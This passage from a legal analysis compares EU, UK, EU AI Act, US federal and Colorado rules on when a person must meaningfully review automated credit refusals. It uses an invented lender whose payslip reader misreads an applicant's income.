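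Article 22 clearly covers 2,000 of the invented lender's 3,842 refused applicants each month. If the directive applies to the loans, it covers all 3,842, including the 60 whom officers rejected against the system's advice, because software read every applicant's payslip and calculated every score. Its right to human review doesn't depend on a refusal, so the 6,158 successful applicants have it too.

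Human intervention under paragraph 8 has three parts. Consumers can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can give the lender their own point of view. They can also request a review of both the assessment and the decision on granting the credit. Although this third part says only "request", the paragraph opens with a right to "request and obtain" human intervention, so a lender would have a weak argument for declining a review.

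When the lender rejects an application, it must also inform the consumer without delay and, where applicable, disclose that the assessment was based on automated processing, mention the right to human assessment, and explain how to contest the decision. "Based on" could be narrower than "involves", but a lender gains little from exploiting the difference because paragraph 8 separately requires it to inform consumers of their right.

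Unlike Article 22, paragraph 8 contains no prohibition, so a lender needs no exception under the directive to keep rejecting applications automatically, provided that it reviews the cases of people who ask. The lender must still comply with the GDPR. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, which has its own human-oversight duties, are needed to complement the directive.

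The low threshold will sometimes require a colleague to repeat a review, even if the first officer spent an hour on the file, and lenders may object that this wastes effort. The alternative is to argue about how carefully the first officer looked, when only the lender has evidence of that. A repeat review of a well-documented file should also be quick.

Other parts of Article 18 concern errors a reviewer would look for. Lenders must verify the information they use, where necessary against independently verifiable documents, so checking an extracted income against the bank statement helps to meet a legal duty as well as improving accuracy. They may not treat social networks as an external source of information or use the sensitive data that the GDPR protects. If a lender's automated system misreads €2,400 as €4,200 and the loan is granted, the lender can't later cancel the agreement or change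 it to the consumer's disadvantage because the assessment was faulty, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

The directive applies only to consumer loans, excludes mortgages, and generally has an upper limit of €100,000. It covers the €10,000 personal loan from the earlier example, but not a loan to a small business.

Lenders have had to comply since 20 November 2026, through national laws that implement the directive. An applicant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that implements it late, applicants may be unable to use the right against a bank until the national law is in place. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Digital Policy Alert's entry, which lists the directive as implemented on 20 November 2026, gives the EU-wide date and doesn't show whether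 each country's law was ready.

The way a country writes the directive into its own law could also weaken the right. In a presentation on the directive, Muller noted that Germany's draft bill included all the obligations on creditworthiness assessments but did not specify the duty to explain credit decisions. If a country's final law is equally vague, lenders there can use the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as a guide to what a useful explanation contains. A lender that operates in several countries should check each national law for deadlines and any details on who must carry out the review.

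### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

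The new UK test is similar to many readings of "solely", but the consequences differ. An EU lender may refuse credit by solely automated means only if an exception applies. A UK lender may generally do so on any ordinary lawful basis, provided it has safeguards in place. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

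Two restrictions remain. Sensitive data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, much as in the EU. A lender also can't make automated decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes in the public interest.

Applicants who receive a significant, solely automated decision must get information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention if they ask for it, and a way to contest the result. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A refusal from January 2026 still falls under the old Article 22.

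Ministers can adjust the test without a new Act. With Parliament's approval, they may make regulations stating that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. For instance, the regulations could cover cases where an officer sees a recommendation before opening the file.

The regulator's most detailed reading of the test so far is a draft. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published on 31 March, uses "ADM" for automated decision-making. For involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

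- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough because some applicants never get one. If the invented lender replaced its officers' review of recommended rejections with a monthly sample, every refusal outside the sample would become solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's data doesn't count as human review either. In one of the draft's examples, the ICO considers a bank's decisions solely automated when its system sets higher credit-card limits based on customers' spending and repayment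 history and no person checks them unless a customer objects.

According to the draft, an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud can also be a significant decision. The same reasoning could apply to flagged loan applications that expire before anyone opens them.

The ICO says that a system is not making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. This example is a poor basis for the invented lender to claim the same about its rule against debt ratios above 40%. That rule uses the applicant's own income and debts to evaluate their finances, whereas accepting a type of card requires no judgment about the customer. The ICO also lists automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect in the same draft. Until the final text settles the point, a cautious lender would apply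 the safeguards to the rule.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement takes place while the lender is making the decision, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. Human intervention is a review that the applicant requests afterwards. Offering this review does not make the original refusal a human decision. The reviewer should have access to the original facts, consider any new evidence, and be able to change the result. The lender must act within one month, or within three if the request is complex and the lender explains the delay.

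The draft suggests telling a loan applicant what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. It also recommends monitoring the outcomes of reviews. If reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, the system may need repair.

The draft guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. In a document on online advertising dated 13 November, the regulator still called the guidance forthcoming. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance stays available until the final version is published. Many of the draft's criteria for a good reviewer use "should", the regulator's word for good practice, rather than "must", which it uses for legal requirements. A court would start from the Act. Still, ICO's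 *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the regulator has a reason to make the final text specific.

On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the ICO as the UK's data protection regulator, with the same powers, as the government department DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Regulations in force since 12 May require the new regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that responses to an autumn consultation on AI agents will inform the code. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the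 law.

### The EU's proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 as well. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, would replace the prohibition with a list of cases in which companies may make automated decisions. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. The invented lender would then have much less difficulty showing that automation is "necessary" for the contract, since it would no longer matter whether one extra employee could review the 2,000 rejections. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

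The proposal met resistance from member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October. They will now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The October text may differ from the early draft on Article 22, and Parliament could reopen the question. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

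Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force until Parliament and the Council adopt a new text. Changing it would not remove the separate right to human review in the Consumer Credit Directive, so a lender that ended its review process in the hope of a looser GDPR would still have to review the cases of consumers who asked.

### One signed refusal under each test

The officer described earlier signed 2,000 refusals in a year, all in line with the score. One was for a €10,000 personal loan, with a score supplied by a credit agency. In one version, the officer signed after 40 seconds without opening the payslip. In the other, the officer had the authority to approve the loan, compared the payslip with the bank statement, checked the applicant's debts, and concluded that the applicant could not afford it.

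| Test | Signed after 40 seconds | Checked the file and agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the lender's refusal | Very probably solely automated, so the lender needs an exception and must offer human intervention | Not solely automated |
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the agency's score | An automated decision, if the lender usually treats low scores this way | Uncertain, because the score and the officer's own findings point the same way |
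| Consumer Credit Directive | Right to an explanation and a review | The same right |
| UK GDPR | Very probably solely automated, so all four safeguards apply | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

Of these tests, only the directive's gives the same result in both columns. This matters most to an applicant whom a careful officer misjudged. That applicant can still ask for a review in the EU, but has no right to human intervention under the UK's new articles because a human made the decision.

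The score's legal status depends on how the lender uses scores overall, not on this one file. Even if the officer examined this file carefully, colleagues may follow low scores without examining the files, and the lender as a whole may draw strongly on the scores. The agency may then owe the applicant an explanation of the score, even though the lender's own refusal falls outside Article 22.

The lender also has to prove whether a refusal was solely automated. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a company must be able to show that it follows the rules on processing personal data, so a record of each officer's review has legal value. If the lender has only a signature and a review time of 40 seconds, it should treat the refusal as solely automated.

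The lender could avoid most arguments about who qualifies by offering a review to everyone it refuses. In the UK, this would satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, though the applicant would still need the information and the chance to respond. In the EU, it would not make an unlawful automated refusal lawful, because the lender needs an exception when it makes the decision. The reviewer also has to open the original payslip, because the summary screen will still show €2,400.

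## Classifying the system under the EU AI Act

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give rights to applicants whose data a lender has processed. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, classifies AI systems and places most of its duties on the companies that supply and use them. If a lender's system is "high-risk" under the Act, these companies have duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. For credit systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

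The class depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

### What the credit entry covers and leaves out

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies) or establishing their credit score. Mazzini and Bagni point out in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* that the proposal for the Act already classified such systems as high-risk.

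The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading of this entry. It explains that a credit score often determines whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and that a faulty system can discriminate. A high-risk system is still legal but must meet stricter requirements.

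The guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so a lender should check whether the draft's examples have changed.

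A credit-scoring system stays on the Act's high-risk list even if an officer signs every decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. This avoids a circularity that supervisors' risk tiers allow, where a system's tier requires human review and the presence of a reviewer then lowers the tier.

Point 5(b) does not cover models that score companies from their balance sheets. The draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. It excludes systems that score an unincorporated business from business data alone, even though sole traders are natural persons. This last exclusion is hard to defend, since a sole trader has no separate company to carry the debt.

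The entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. According to the draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, as with a tool that looks for forged payslips. Such a tool remains excluded even if the lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. This leaves a gap when a lender freezes every flagged application and lets it expire after 30 days, because the flag then has the effect of a refusal but the tool is still a fraud detector under the Act.

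The draft also excludes systems that only set prices or value collateral, but a system that assesses the borrower and sets the interest rate in an integrated process is high-risk. It also excludes systems that serve only "non-essential" products, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. The provider has to prove that the system serves only those products, and a system used for both essential and non-essential products is high-risk. A system for general personal loans of €10,000, which borrowers might spend on a car or a holiday, is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

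### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions, all meant to identify systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This is the closest the classification comes to a test of reliance, but the provider judges the influence from the system's intended task, before any officer has used the system. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

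The first condition for the exemption is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. A lender's tool could qualify if it sorts uploaded files into "payslips", "bank statements" and "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. A tool that spots incomplete forms and returns them to the applicant could also qualify. The sorting tool would lose the exemption if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because that value judgment could steer the officer.

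A system can also qualify by improving the result of a finished human activity. For example, after an officer has decided a case and written the refusal letter, software can rewrite the letter in plainer language or point out that the officer's memo gives the income as €4,200 on one page and €2,400 on another. It can't replace the officer's conclusion with its own, because an "improvement" must not change the applicant's legal or economic position.

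The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. After officers have finished the month's cases, a lender could run a tool that flags refusals inconsistent with earlier decisions on similar files. The tool would have to show where the discrepancy lies, and a person would have to review the case properly before changing anything. The tool may not derive new criteria from the old decisions and propose a fresh assessment.

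Finally, the Act exempts preparatory tasks, which come before the assessment. An officer with an application from a seasonal worker could use a search tool to find the lender's policy on irregular income. The tool supplies general information and does not evaluate the applicant. If it also recommended how to treat this applicant's income, its task would no longer be preparatory.

A provider that uses an exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand this documentation and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, shortened the registration form but kept the duties to document and register.

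### Why profiling rules out an exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a credit tool profiles people if its purpose is to evaluate something about them, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

A credit score for an individual is profiling, so its provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling the score preparatory or pointing out that an officer makes the decision. Copying an income of €4,200 into a field doesn't evaluate the applicant, but labelling that income "unstable" judges their economic situation and very probably counts as profiling.

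A tool can lose its exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. In one of the European Commission's examples, a recruitment tool looks for departures from past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It loses its exemption because it profiles the recruiters. Similarly, a lender's tool that finds unusual refusals could be exempt, but it probably isn't if it also rates the officers who made them.

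### Document readers, summaries and flags

The draft's credit examples don't make clear how to classify tools with the most modest functions. The closest examples come from public benefits. One system summarises medical reports for a case handler and is exempt because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Another translates applications written in a foreign language, and the draft treats this translation as unavoidable but not decisive.

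Under the draft, a document extraction tool such as a payslip reader could be exempt on its own, because it turns unstructured data into structured data, which the Act's explanatory text gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and it applies the same approach to linked AI agents. A component can then lose an exemption it would have had on its own.

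At the invented lender, the payslip reader supplies the income that the engine uses to calculate the debt ratio and refuse applicants. The rule against ratios above 40% is probably not AI by itself, because the Act's definition isn't meant to cover rules that people wrote out in full. But the reader and the scoring model are AI, and the refusal depends on the reader's income figure, so it is safer to classify the reader as part of a high-risk system.

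A vendor could object that this reading leaves little of the exemption, since lenders extract incomes to use them. The objection is fair, and the translation example supports it, because a mistranslated income can also cause a refusal. It is strongest for a separate product that shows the extracted figure beside the payslip for an officer to check, and weakest for an extraction tool built into an engine that refuses applicants automatically.

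| Tool in the credit process | Likely class under the draft | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents and marks duplicates | Exempt | It judges neither the applicant nor the documents' value |
| Reads incomes into an engine that refuses automatically | High-risk, as part of the combined system | Its output feeds the refusal |
| Shows an extracted income beside the payslip for checking | Uncertain | The figure still enters the assessment |
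| Summarises a file that the officer must also read | Probably exempt | The officer decides from the documents |
| Summarises a file and recommends refusal | High-risk | It evaluates the individual case |
| Flags a possibly forged payslip | Outside point 5(b) | Fraud detection is its main purpose |
| Flags spending that suggests trouble repaying | High-risk | It profiles the applicant |

The summary tool in the fourth row can probably be exempt if the provider's documentation requires officers to open the file, but a busy officer may ignore that instruction and read only the summary. A lender that buys an exempt tool should therefore still measure how much its officers rely on it.

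### What Article 14 means by human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to implement. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so autonomy affects the oversight required, although it does not determine the system's class.

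The people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For credit, the first item might mean that the officer knows the model's training data includes few recent immigrants. The fourth means that the officer must be able to enter a different result, and that the lender's software must not later restore the original. Awareness of automation bias is harder to demonstrate. A lender can record that an officer attended a course on it, but only a test with planted errors would show whether the officer still accepts wrong recommendations.

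Article 14 requires that someone have these powers, but it doesn't expressly require that person to review every application. The Act is more demanding for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. A deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for credit refusals.

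A human on the loop may be enough to satisfy Article 14. An employee who notices a jump in refusals and stops the engine is intervening in the way the article describes, even though this does not reopen the applications the engine has already refused.

The wording of Article 14 leaves room for a stricter reading. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a dashboard will not reveal that one applicant's payslip was misread. A court could decide that oversight of a highly autonomous system that rejects applications is effective only if some individual refusals are checked. However, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive are clearer about when a lender must review a particular case.

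### The deployer's duties and the right to an explanation

Even if the lender bought the system, it has duties as a deployer under Article 26. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who can see a wrong refusal but needs a director's permission to change it would be a poor choice for this role.

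The lender must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system presents a serious risk, the lender must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, including when an officer signs the refusal.

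Article 27 requires a lender to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight. The EU's 2026 amendments allow the lender to reuse relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment and require the EU's AI Office to supply a questionnaire template.

Article 86, whose wording is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives the applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

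Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover both the careful officer's refusal and the one signed after 40 seconds. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a review. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively. That would mean stating the income the lender used, as with explanations under the GDPR.

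An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. The Act supports this, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. For most consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive already gives applicants an explanation. Article 86 could matter more for a mortgage refusal that an officer signed after considering a score, because the directive excludes mortgages and the GDPR's rule may not apply.

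### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay alongside changes to the GDPR, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The new date covers the classification rules, Article 14 and the duties of providers and deployers, including the fundamental-rights assessment.

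The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and that the others are still in development.

If a system is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to its operators only after a significant change to its design. According to the European Union's explanatory text, this exception also covers later copies of the same model, as long as the design remains unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

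If the invented lender launches its rejection engine in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the engine could go on refusing 2,000 people a month without ever coming under Article 14. A lender might hesitate to improve an old model because doing so could trigger the full set of duties. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a scoring model on new loans counts as a significant change, so the lender should record why it thinks a given update does or doesn't count.

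The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it, because the article is in a different chapter. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, which is still the Act's general date of application. But the right depends on the system being "high-risk", and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. That delay and the exception for existing systems would make an earlier claim difficult to win. Applicants have a firmer basis in the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

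Since February 2025, lenders have had to take measures on the AI literacy of staff who use these systems, whatever the system's risk class. The 2026 regulation softened this into a duty to support the development of AI literacy, and lenders do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### How the Act fits with banking rules

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for banks, compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but expected that fitting the two sets of rules together would take some work.

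The Act lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements by complying with financial law. An institution that follows EU rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the duty to monitor a high-risk system and most of the duty to run a quality-management system. It can also keep the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires. These provisions do not cover the design of human oversight under Article 14 or the duty to assign that oversight to competent people.

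Even compatible rules can give a lender conflicting incentives. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that wants to use its own credit ratings to calculate its capital must show that those ratings play an essential role in approving credit. Supervisors want this because a bank has more reason to keep a model accurate if it relies on the model itself. Under data-protection law, however, heavy reliance on a score is evidence that the score itself counts as the decision.

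A bank can satisfy both by using the rating in every case while giving officers real authority to depart from it. It also needs to measure different errors for different purposes, because banking supervision is mainly concerned with loans that default, and a model can perform well by that standard while wrongly refusing people who would have repaid.

### Intended purpose and actual use

The Act requires a provider to classify a system before anyone uses it. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU looked at how lenders used a score. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

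Under the judgment, a credit agency's score can be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The Act classifies the scoring system as high-risk in both cases, and the European Commission says that the organisation running the system need not be the one that makes the lending decision.

The fraud tool that freezes applications falls outside point 5(b) of Annex III because of its intended purpose. However, letting the frozen applications expire could amount to a solely automated refusal under the GDPR, which a lender that checked only the AI Act would miss.

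Classifying a system by its purpose lets the provider know its duties before anyone applies for credit, in time to design the override button. A test based on use can catch habits that no designer intended, but often only after lenders have refused many applicants. The Act partly covers changes in use. Under Article 25, a lender that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

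A lender that buys a general summarising tool and then uses it to rank loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Normally the original supplier must help with documentation and technical access, but the European Union's 2026 amendments exempt the supplier if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the lender would have to document and test a model that it may have no way to inspect.

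## Checking the rules in the United States, China, Brazil and South Korea

The United States, China, Brazil and South Korea have different rules on when a person must review a credit decision. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or software made the decision. It gives applicants no general right to a human reviewer, although some states are adding one. In China, banks define which applications need a manual check. Brazil lets people request a review of an automated decision, but software may do the review. South Koreans can ask a lender to explain an automated evaluation and recalculate it.

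### US federal law requires reasons but no reviewer

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation's text as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

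These duties apply at every level of automation. The commentary covers each route an application can take through a decision engine:

- If a score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the score used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- If a fixed rule refused the applicant automatically, the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered it.
- If a person refused on judgment, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed.
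- If the score fell into a "gray band" and a person then refused, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

At the invented lender, the 2,000 automatic refusals follow the fixed-rule route, so each letter must name the debt ratio. The 1,842 refusals that officers sign after a referral look like gray-band cases. An officer who signs after 40 seconds without opening the payslip has reviewed almost nothing, so can't honestly add any reasons to those from the score. Regulation B doesn't require the officer to read the file, but it makes inventing a reason afterwards risky.

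Under the commentary, a lender that refuses credit based on a score can choose the reasons for refusal in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scores 135.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
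|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Savings | 55 | 50 | None |

The letter would give the debt ratio and length of residence as the main reasons. Decision-tree models don't add up points this way, but a lender may use any method that produces substantially similar results.

A letter can meet this standard without revealing a mistake. Suppose the payslip reader recorded an income of €2,400 instead of €4,200, so the applicant got only 20 points for the debt ratio. The letter correctly names the debt ratio as a factor in the score. Under the commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant may never see the €2,400 figure. Another federal law, the Fair Credit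 Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they used a credit report, along with any credit score they used. That helps people find errors in their credit records, but the payslip error is in the lender's own file.

Regulation B deals better with refusals that lenders don't record as refusals. The hypothetical lender described earlier froze flagged applications, let them expire after 30 days and counted them as withdrawn. Under the commentary, a lender can skip the notice only if the applicant "expressly withdraws", which these applicants never did. A lender that lacks information may refuse the application as incomplete or send a written notice of incompleteness. It can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough data to decide and refused on other grounds. A lender that uses a script to close files with missing documents therefore has to send a proper notice.

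The CFPB said in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, agrees in Sexton (2026), *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, saying, "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'" The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation itself, so it doesn't depend on whether the agency keeps the circulars in force.

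Federal regulators address human oversight mainly through bank examinations. Sexton, citing a Reuters report that relies on three unnamed sources, writes that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks to map their use of AI in lending, explain what human oversight exists and show whether they can shut a system down. The regulators have relied on existing rules for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection, and the OCC has since added its November framework for examiners. None of this gives a refused applicant the right to demand a human reviewer. Particular programmes can be stricter. For example, a lender may not refuse an FHA-insured mortgage solely on the scorecard's assessment.

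### Colorado adds a right to human review

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give many refused applicants a right to human review. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" in several fields, including financial and lending services.

The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. This is close to a legal test of reliance, and an officer's signature doesn't exempt a decision from the act.

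If the invented lender operated in Colorado, the act would cover its 2,000 automatic refusals and very probably the 1,782 refusals in which officers followed a recommendation. The 60 refusals that officers made against the system's advice are harder to classify, because the officers may still have relied on a ratio that the software calculated.

Colorado's act covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for a decision about an individual. It doesn't require machine learning, so the rule against debt ratios above 40% very likely counts, although that rule alone probably isn't AI under the EU's AI Act. Colorado's act excludes calculators and some spreadsheets, but those exclusions don't cover a rule that sends refusals.

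The act exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review. It also exempts narrow data-processing tasks if they neither generate an inference about the consumer nor materially influence the decision. A tool that sorts uploaded documents should be exempt. The payslip reader probably isn't, because the income it extracts determines whether the applicant passes the debt-ratio limit. The act also excludes fraud-prevention activities, so an applicant whose flagged file expires may have to rely on the federal notice.

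A lender must tell people before it uses a covered system, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and provide a simple way to request more information, such as the system's name and the sources of the data. An adverse outcome can also be a loan on materially worse terms than similar applicants get, if those terms are likely to limit the person's access to credit. Someone offered a loan at a very high interest rate may therefore have the same rights as someone refused a loan.

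The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information about the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors.

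The duty to consider primary evidence is especially useful in credit decisions because reviewers must look at the payslip as well as the summary screen.

### What "commercially reasonable" could mean

Lenders in Colorado must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender might argue that it can't afford to reconsider thousands of refusals. The cost depends on how many people ask. If 5% of the 3,782 applicants covered in the example requested a review, the lender would have about 189 cases a month. At 45 minutes each, they would take roughly 142 hours, slightly less than one full-time job, and a lender of this size would struggle to call that unreasonable. If everyone asked, the reviews would take more than 2,800 hours a month, and the lender's argument would be much stronger.

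Colorado's attorney general has to clarify the review duty in rules by the day the act takes effect. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* summarises the August draft, which would require a lender to acknowledge a review request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The lender would also have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime when possible. The reviewer would have to know the subject and, where feasible, be independent. For severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, the draft would reverse the presumption about whether review is required.

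The August draft also barred reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to assist them. This would stop a lender from using a second model to approve the first model's answer, but it may go too far. The act's definition is broad enough that the ban might also cover software that compares the extracted income with the bank statement, which could find the €2,400 error in seconds. A reviewer can make the same comparison by hand, but a ban on tools that recommend a result would have prevented approval by a second model without discouraging the comparison.

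Business groups have disputed how to judge the reviewers. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the test should be whether reviewers are able to override the system, not how often they do. The Chamber has a point about frequency, since an attentive team and an inattentive one can both override 18 of 1,800 recommendations. But ability alone is too weak a test, because the act requires a reviewer who doesn't default to the output. The officer who signed 2,000 refusals could have overridden every one. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would give better evidence than either measure.

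The department revised its draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revision kept the January date and offered businesses only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Banking groups were among those that raised the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Lenders should check the final text for the deadlines and the ban on assisted review.

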